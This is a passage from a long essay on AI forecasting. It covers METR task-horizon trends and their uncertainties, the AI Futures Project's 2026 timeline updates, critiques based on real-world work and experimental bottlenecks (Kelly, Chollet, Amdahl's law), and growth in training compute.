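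The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, and its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is somewhat wider, so a constant chance of failure is probably not the full explanation.

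Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

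### From seven months per doubling to under four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. In the trend Kwa and colleagues fitted to these and ten other leading systems, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending that trend, they projected a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

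Systems released since then have mostly been above that line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, put it at 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this speedup came from changing the tasks. The new set made the line steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

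Even so, the speedup is probably real. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the ECI's growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024, and that index covers far more than METR's tasks. The post translates the faster METR trend into growth of about tenfold a year. It also described a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026, but that slowdown has not arrived. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. Recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

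### Longer horizons are harder to measure

The same progress has made the measurements less precise. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that by early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There she raised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR would still be able to measure it. A working week in November is well above her first guess and below her second, but with intervals this wide, neither guess should be judged too strictly.

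The intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best systems, and METR has timed people on few of those. Its January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only 5 of them. With so little data, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a great deal. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few failures on short tasks and could fall more steeply.

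Outside analysts have found the growth rate more trustworthy than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

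Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get harder for an AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the fast growth in horizons below 30 minutes, but the best systems had passed that point by 2025 and their horizons kept doubling.

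*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. AI systems were weak on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and checking is easy for code and mathematics but much harder for choosing a research direction. A trend measured mainly on checkable tasks may therefore be faster than progress in the judgement that research needs.

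### From a week's work to a year's

Suppose the best 50% horizon in November 2026 is 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year about 20 months later, in July 2028.

A company handing over year-long projects would probably want better than even odds of success. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, reaching a year at 80% takes 2.3 more doublings than reaching it at 50%. On the same curve, the 95% horizon is about 30 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so reaching a year at 95% takes 4.9 more doublings than at 50%.

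| Doubling time | One-year tasks at 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 2028 | November 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | April 2029 | January 2030 |
| 7 months | March 2030 | July 2031 | January 2033 |

As with the brain estimates, an error in the starting point moves the date much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in November was only 20 hours, every date in the middle row moves 3.6 months later. The last column is the least reliable because METR doesn't have enough short tasks to measure very high success rates, and the curve may not hold at those rates. That column also assumes that the gap between horizons at different success rates stays the same as the horizons grow, which was roughly true of the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's 2025 data.

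None of these dates is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A system could finish most year-long software tasks and still choose poor research questions. To predict automated research from progress on coding tasks, a forecaster needs a model of how the two are connected.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI come later.

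The model ties these milestones to effective compute. It simulates growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, which speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A forecaster must estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon such a system would have and used METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

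*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two large weaknesses in that step. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. An AI that can keep a project on track for a year may need little extra skill to keep it on track for ten, so later doublings could come more quickly. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. This is the same kind of sum as Solomonoff's, and a small change in the 10% changes the date a lot.

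So in August they added two other anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of their method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, chose a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

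Estimates of the present uplift vary a lot. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. An experiment by METR found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would trade 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 for research work as a whole. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for coding is reasonable given this evidence. Starting from 1.2 instead delays the date by only a year, to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 delays it to spring 2030.

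The other new anchor is the revenue of AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and customers are unlikely to keep increasing their spending that fast on agents that don't help them. Lifland and colleagues were surprised and somewhat encouraged that all three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the anchors set only the threshold and the rest of the model is the same for all three. An error in how the model treats research labour or chips would therefore affect all three dates.

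### Three updates in 2026

The project revised its forecasts, which assume no deliberate slowdown, in April, August and November, and each time the dates moved closer.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The update used METR's revised tasks and added newly tested systems, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, nearly eleven doublings short of a year, so on a straight extrapolation the shorter doubling time alone brings the one-year horizon forward by about 16 months.

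Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that moves the forecast another six months earlier. This adjustment is harder to defend than the first, because the measured trend didn't change, only his opinion of how far it had to go. A forecaster who lowers the requirement whenever a system is impressive will tend to predict that it will be met soon.

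The August revision changed the methods more than the dates. Kokotajlo's median became November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. All three were very unsure of these dates. Lifland, for example, left a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

In November the dates moved much further, mainly because Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. All the forecasters moved their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

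They reached the new date in several ways. In one, they kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median of those runs had a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, but such runs were very unlikely under the model. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does, and another extrapolated from how much more AI helps with each additional ECI point.

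When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, the model or the measurement may be wrong, or the event may just have been unlikely. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model, but they couldn't establish which part of it had failed. It seems right to move the forecast dates earlier after a surprise like this. But the new dates don't seem to warrant much confidence, because the forecasters don't yet know what they got wrong and the main evidence is one assessment of one company.

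### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this whole approach no longer reflects real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the charts with how well AI agents do the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give them. To make the comparison fair, Naam converts the ECI score of each company's system into the time horizon that METR's trend implies. At 80% success, that horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for staff tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizons in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 runaway scenario, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

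Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is 12 minutes. He calculates that the best system on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times as long. He attributes the gap to researchers building benchmarks from clear-cut tasks, so that a computer can mark the results, and leaving out the mess of ordinary work. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted.

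In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better systems and better choices of task may both have contributed. According to an OpenAI report from September, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, someone had stepped in at least once.

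METR's formula can convert these success rates into time horizons. If tasks in the two groups typically take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2¼ hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These figures are rough, since each curve has just two points and the 80% horizon is far outside them. But they fit Naam's 12 minutes fairly well, and they suggest that he found slow growth because he looked at the 80% horizon. At 50%, the agents improved at close to the benchmark's pace.

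Flawed requests can lower the 80% horizon even if agents are capable. Some requests are vague, impossible, or dependent on something broken. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons whatever their length, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% fail, it has to succeed at all the rest. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but nobody can remove faulty requests from a working day at OpenAI. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum.

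The best reply to Naam's ratios is that METR and OpenAI may be timing different people. METR times contractors who have never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for a researcher who already knows the code, it would give the same task a much shorter time than METR would. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times. The sample was small and the classifier may not have worked this way, but this difference could plausibly explain most of the original gap.

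A factor of 33 is five doublings, so even the full gap, if it stays constant, would delay a forecast by only 18 months at the recent pace, or about three years at seven months per doubling. A widening gap would weaken the forecast much more, because it would mean that performance on real work is improving more slowly. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers four months and one success rate. He cannot check it against Anthropic's data, where the AI Futures Project found its strongest evidence, because the company redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

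Some milestones require more reliability than others. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to a researcher who checks its results, so uplift can grow quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moves. A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, has to work without people to catch its failures. If the 50% horizon inside the companies keeps doubling while the 80% horizon stays near 15 minutes, AI research will speed up considerably, but the companies will still need human researchers, and the forecasts for 2027 will be too early.

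## The case from interaction limits: why thinking faster may not be enough

The 2027 forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher concern work done almost entirely on computers. People who believe in an interaction limit often accept early dates for machines that think as well as people. They doubt that much else would follow quickly, because an AI that thinks faster soon has to wait for the results of its experiments.

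### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave this view its best-known statement in *Thinkism*, a late-2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He saw nothing in the universe or in the human mind that would prevent a machine from being as smart as people, and he thought a smarter one might well exist before 2045. But he wrote that if such a machine appeared on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, "not much" would happen the next day.

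Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading every paper and thinking about it, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Somebody has to run experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models can run very fast, but researchers have to check them against real cells, and those checks take as long as the processes in the cells take.

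Kelly has no doubt that AI would speed up science, and he expects it to generate questions that no human would ask. He rules out only instant results. He predicts that people will keep wondering why the singularity hasn't come, then realise that it already has, with benefits that came slowly and that nobody foresaw.

This argument is strong against a transformation within days but much weaker against one that takes ten years, because Kelly never estimates how many experiments a cure for ageing would need or how long each would last. The collider example is also overstated, because smarter physicists might find something new in data that existing colliders have already recorded.

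The scenario that Kelly criticizes begins with an AI solving protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of most single proteins, often within minutes, where a laboratory might need months to measure one. Its predictions replaced a huge number of experiments, but only because it could learn from structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring.

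### Learning from a simulation

The computer scientist Nick Szabo raised a similar doubt about machine learning. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score them, and make new candidates by varying the best. The score usually comes from a simulation, so the program learns about the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. Engineers can simulate electronic circuits well, and evolutionary algorithms have produced some useful circuits. Simulations of most other things leave out too much for the results to be useful.

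Szabo expected the same of other learning methods. AI would improve a lot in fields that people can simulate and only slowly elsewhere, without any runaway improvement. He also thought that evolutionary programs could not evolve better versions of themselves, because the only way to simulate a future run of such a program is to run it. This last point matters less than it seems to for AI research, because running the program is the experiment and needs only chips, though these may be scarce.

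Experience with robots mostly fits Szabo's view. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) describes how the startup Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, where it collected years of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further adjustment. The same strategy works less well for many other tasks, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but not yet law, architecture or sales. He doubts the massive disruption many people expect in other professions will arrive in 2027 or 2028.

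Landgrebe and Smith make a much stronger claim, that brains aren't computers. Simon (2024) reconstructs their argument in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* in order to reject it. Some complex systems are impossible to model accurately because tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Yet people cope in a world full of such systems. According to the argument, if brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems accurately, which is impossible.

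The argument's doubtful step is its claim that a computer needs an accurate model to cope with these systems. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of how air moves, by measuring the temperature and correcting errors. A more capable machine could do the same with harder problems, but it would need timely feedback. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that these systems cannot be accurately simulated, AI will depend even more on how quickly it can act and observe the results.

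### Chollet and the brain in a jar

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, other people and a culture as well as a brain. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He points to children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal human abilities. He also doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. If he is right, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping.

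Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He takes this to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He notes that the theorem gives full weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, unlike the world we live in.

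He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule starts with no knowledge of the particular coin. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets roughly the right answer within a dozen flips and a close one within a couple of hundred. It works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. People are more general than the rule, because they would also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule can't represent. So generality comes in degrees, and people have enough of it to walk on the Moon.

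This disposes of the theorem, but the coin also illustrates a limit that cleverness doesn't remove. If the flips are independent and the true frequency of heads is p, the typical error of an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 73% coin, the error is 3 percentage points after about 220 flips and 1 point after about 1,970. Cutting the error to a third always takes nine times as many flips. A cleverer observer can do better only by learning from something else, such as the shape of the coin. Medical trials have the same problem when patients respond unpredictably, which is one reason they need so many patients.

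Yudkowsky's main counterexample to Chollet is AlphaGo Zero. People learn the board game Go from stronger players and from a vast record of old games. DeepMind's program had neither, and it reached a level far above any human in three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between Go and the more general problems that people solve. But the program could simulate Go perfectly from its rules, so it could play millions of games at no risk and know for certain who had won each one. That meets the condition Szabo set, and medicine doesn't meet it. Chollet was wrong if he meant that a machine always needs human culture around it, but he still has a point about any field where ideas can only be tested accurately in the real world.

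### Milliseconds and days

Quinn Dougherty's *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* (2026) describes the problem in terms of an AI's sensors and actuators, the channels it uses to observe and act. A software build command can run a lot of code and return detailed error messages in milliseconds. An AI testing a protein might have to hire someone to order it from a laboratory, which takes far longer. Even if the protein arrived in 72 hours, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, an AI that took one second per build could build a program 259,200 times while it waited. Error messages also usually identify the line containing the mistake, whereas a failed protein test may show only that the protein didn't work.

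Dougherty distinguishes an AI clever enough to get nanotechnology right at the first attempt from one that could get there only through a lot of trial and error. Discussions of a sudden takeoff often treat these two abilities as one. In the most extreme older scenarios, only seconds passed between the first AGI and self-replicating machines that consume everything, so the AI had to improve itself straight to the point where it could succeed at the first attempt. People who agree about how fast AI improves itself can therefore still disagree about what happens next, because they disagree about how hard nanotechnology is. Dougherty complains that philosophers of science have done too little to measure how complex different fields are, which makes such disagreements hard to state precisely.

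Engineers can at least measure the channels that connect an AI to the world. billjackson7, in *Interface bound agents #3*, gives an example with sound. An AI that receives 100 samples a second can reconstruct frequencies only up to 50 hertz. Speech lies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so the AI can't follow a conversation however intelligent it is. At 8,000 samples a second, it gets telephone-quality sound. A slow output channel similarly limits an AI's influence on its surroundings. Biologists have a harder problem because, as Plesa (2026) points out in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, no instrument is fast, broad and harmless to the cell at once.

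Feedback also affects how well human experts perform. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and accountants perform well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly, and in some such fields experienced people are hardly better than novices. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was a mistake, and never learns what would have happened if the prisoners who stayed inside had been released.

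It seems unlikely that accountants are much more intelligent than psychologists, so the list is decent evidence that feedback can matter more than ability. This would apply less strictly to an AI, because thousands of copies could pool what they learn from thousands of cases, which no parole officer can do. But pooling doesn't make the outcome of any one case arrive sooner.

### Invention, application and adoption

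Even a successful experiment changes little until people use the result. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build their forecast on this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense too. They separate three stages:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
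- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision to use the products, which then spread through the economy.

Invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They worry less about the pace of invention because it is only one part of the process. If a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into a good product and fifteen to spread, an AI that made the invention instant would cut the total only from 20 years to 18.

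*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis more generally, arguing that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The paper adds that many of these limits should lie outside the AI. This makes the thesis partly a recommendation, which people may not follow. A hospital may insist that a doctor check every decision, but a company racing a rival may drop such checks to save time.

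Narayanan has since applied the argument to AI companies themselves. Commenting on a chart of how much work Anthropic has automated, he warns against treating automated tasks as a fully automated process, or either of them as faster progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but he observes that these companies release new versions only moderately faster and that it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. He expects people to remain a bottleneck as a result, and he thinks this is good because it keeps them in control.

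In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is Good's loop, which the AI Futures Project predicts. The framework therefore can't count as evidence against their forecast, although Narayanan also argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

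Slow adoption also delays some events much more than others. A company that builds an AI researcher can start using it the same day. Hospitals, construction firms and power companies have to satisfy regulators, work around old equipment and retrain staff. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but a weak one against an early Superhuman AI Researcher.

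### How much a fixed wait costs

A formula from computer engineering gives the interaction argument numbers. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. If a share p of a job's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

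However large s becomes, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

A research team that works in ten-week cycles might spend six weeks reading, planning the experiment and analysing the results, and four weeks waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thinks twice as fast as the team would complete the cycle in seven weeks, a speed-up of 1.4 times. At ten times human speed, the cycle would take 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of 2.2 times. With infinitely fast thought, it would still take four weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and all further increases together add only 15%.

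By the same arithmetic, automating 99% of the thinking in the ten-week cycle leaves 4.06 weeks, so progress becomes 2.46 times faster. In a popular argument for the singularity, automating half of AI researchers' work doubles the speed of progress, automating 90% makes it ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster. Those figures are correct only if the researchers' work is the only thing that takes time. Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, calls the argument plainly wrong, according to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs up against the physical world", 2026). He says the main limit on discoveries is a shortage of physical resources for experiments, which in AI research means mostly chips.

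Amdahl's formula can also explain what Narayanan observes in software companies. If everything else stayed the same, the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic would mean AI has eliminated about 41% of the time the work used to take. A company can thus hand nearly all its coding to AI and still progress less than twice as fast, if coding used to take less than half of the total time.

### Needing fewer experiments

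The best reply to Kelly is that the four weeks of waiting, which the formula treats as fixed, can be shortened. *Think Twice* (2013), a direct response to his essay, lists four ways to speed up experimental work. Researchers can run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments to reach an insight that takes a lesser one a thousand.

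Suppose the four weeks of waiting in the example are two consecutive two-week experiments. If a better scientist designs a single two-week experiment that answers both questions, the wait falls to two weeks and the ceiling on the speed-up doubles from 2.5 to 5. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original cycle and the AI needs only a fraction r of the experiments, the ceiling is 1/(w × r). The table shows the speed-up when waiting takes up 40% of the original cycle.

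| Experiments still needed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| One in 10 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| One in 100 | 16 | 100 | 250 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, a tenfold cut in experiments raises the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 10, while another tenfold increase in thinking speed raises it only to 2.5. Faster thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed, because a team that thinks a hundred times faster can do two years' worth of planning for an experiment in about a week. If so, Amdahl's formula understates the value of faster thinking when r stays at 1.

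Running experiments in parallel can save even more. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes two weeks. A laboratory that tests them one at a time may need 39 years. If it can test half of them mixed together, and keep halving whichever group contains the effective compound, it needs ten tests, or 20 weeks. With enough dishes, it can test all 1,024 compounds at once and have the answer in two weeks. Planning and equipment can't shorten the search further, because each test still takes two weeks.

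Parallel tests help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If the compound turns out to be poisonous, chemists have to see what went wrong before they know how to modify it for the next test. A project with twelve such rounds takes at least 24 weeks, however many dishes the laboratory owns. A fast thinker is therefore limited by the number of rounds it can't avoid, multiplied by the length of each. Kelly assumes that the number of unavoidable rounds is large, but his critics think a much better mind could make it small.

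### Would better minds need less evidence?

*Think Twice* supports the critics with discoveries that came surprisingly long after the materials for them existed. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses were widespread from about 1280, yet nobody discovered cells with a microscope until 1665. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator from about 100 BC, had about 30 interlocking gears, and nobody made anything as complex again for more than 1,400 years.

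These examples show that people can overlook something for centuries. It's less clear how often this still happens now that thousands of trained scientists search the same data. Hindsight also makes the examples look easier than they were. A Roman who thought of the balloon would still have had to build several before one flew safely, though each trial would have been quick.

Another of its examples shows that recognition can take very little information. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. But they had all seen pictures of Napoleon before. They only needed enough information to pick him out from the faces they knew, and 168 bits would not have taught anyone what he looked like.

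Sotala gives a similar case from research on expertise. A fire lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. A few odd observations were enough for him because he had built up expectations at earlier fires. An AI that had learned from every recorded fire might need even fewer, but it would be closer to a novice when facing a kind of fire that nobody had recorded.

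*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when innovation was arguably three or four times faster than before. The speed-up came from more money, more scientists and harder work, and an AI could have plenty of all three. The list of wartime inventions is inflated, since radar worked and a jet aircraft had flown before the war began. Even if the estimate is right, a three- or fourfold speed-up is close to the ceilings in the ten-week example, took an enormous effort, and is far short of centuries of progress in a few months.

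Sotala gives the most careful version of the reply. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will work best. Almost by definition, then, a more intelligent system needs less interaction, and the question is how much less. He accepts that prediction has limits. In many systems, such as the weather, small errors grow, so the number of measurements needed rises exponentially with how far ahead one wants to predict. But a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are near it. He concludes that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant abilities in the real world within a fairly short time.

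Sotala's argument shows that r in the formula can be below 1, but it doesn't give a value for r, so it isn't enough to support either I. J. Good's loop or Kelly's rebuttal of it. The value probably depends on the field. A biologist with bad measurements of a cell's chemistry may need new ones however good the analysis is, while a software engineer can often find a bug by reading the code.

### From a ceiling to a date

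Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, frames the dispute as a numerical question. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. How many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, will these fields then make each calendar year?

People who believe in a fast takeoff expect AI to improve itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and then to produce centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories and mines that supply its chips, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

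In these terms, the original ten-week cycle allows at most two and a half years of progress per year, which is close to the sceptics' view. A century of progress in a month would require a 1,200-fold speed-up, so each ten-week cycle would have to finish in 84 minutes, including all the waiting. That is possible only if AI can replace nearly all the slow experiments with reasoning, simulation or much faster tests. Believers in a fast takeoff expect that it can, so for them the quality of thought matters much more than its speed.

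To put a date on the singularity, a forecaster also has to estimate when AI will take over the thinking and how much work remains. If a treatment is 50 years away at the old pace, a 2.5-fold speed-up brings it within 20 years and a 25-fold speed-up within two. The interaction argument shows only that any field that needs slow trials has a ceiling on its speed-up, and that the ceiling differs between fields. The 40% in the example is invented, and a forecast would need a measured figure for each field.

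The ceiling could be high for AI research because most experiments are programs. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson goes further in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). He thinks neither a shortage of data nor a gap between laboratory and real-world performance would stop a software intelligence explosion. Research on ageing is near the opposite extreme. To test directly whether a drug adds twenty years to people's lives, researchers have to follow them for decades. They could finish much sooner with an early measurement, perhaps from a blood sample, that reliably predicted lifespan. A better mind might find one in existing records, but somebody would still have to confirm that it worked for the new drug.

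## Hardware: how long can computing power keep growing?

The hardware-trend argument works only if compute keeps growing until AI can take over AI research. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth this fast will have to slow, because chips, buildings and electricity cost money and take time to produce. The forecasts depend on whether it slows before AI reaches the milestones they predict.

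### A quarter of the growth is faster chips

Epoch AI also splits the growth since 2018 into three parts. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, because the parts multiply.

| | Growth per year | Over seven years | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 11-fold | about a quarter |
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | 39-fold | about two-fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 20-fold | about a third |

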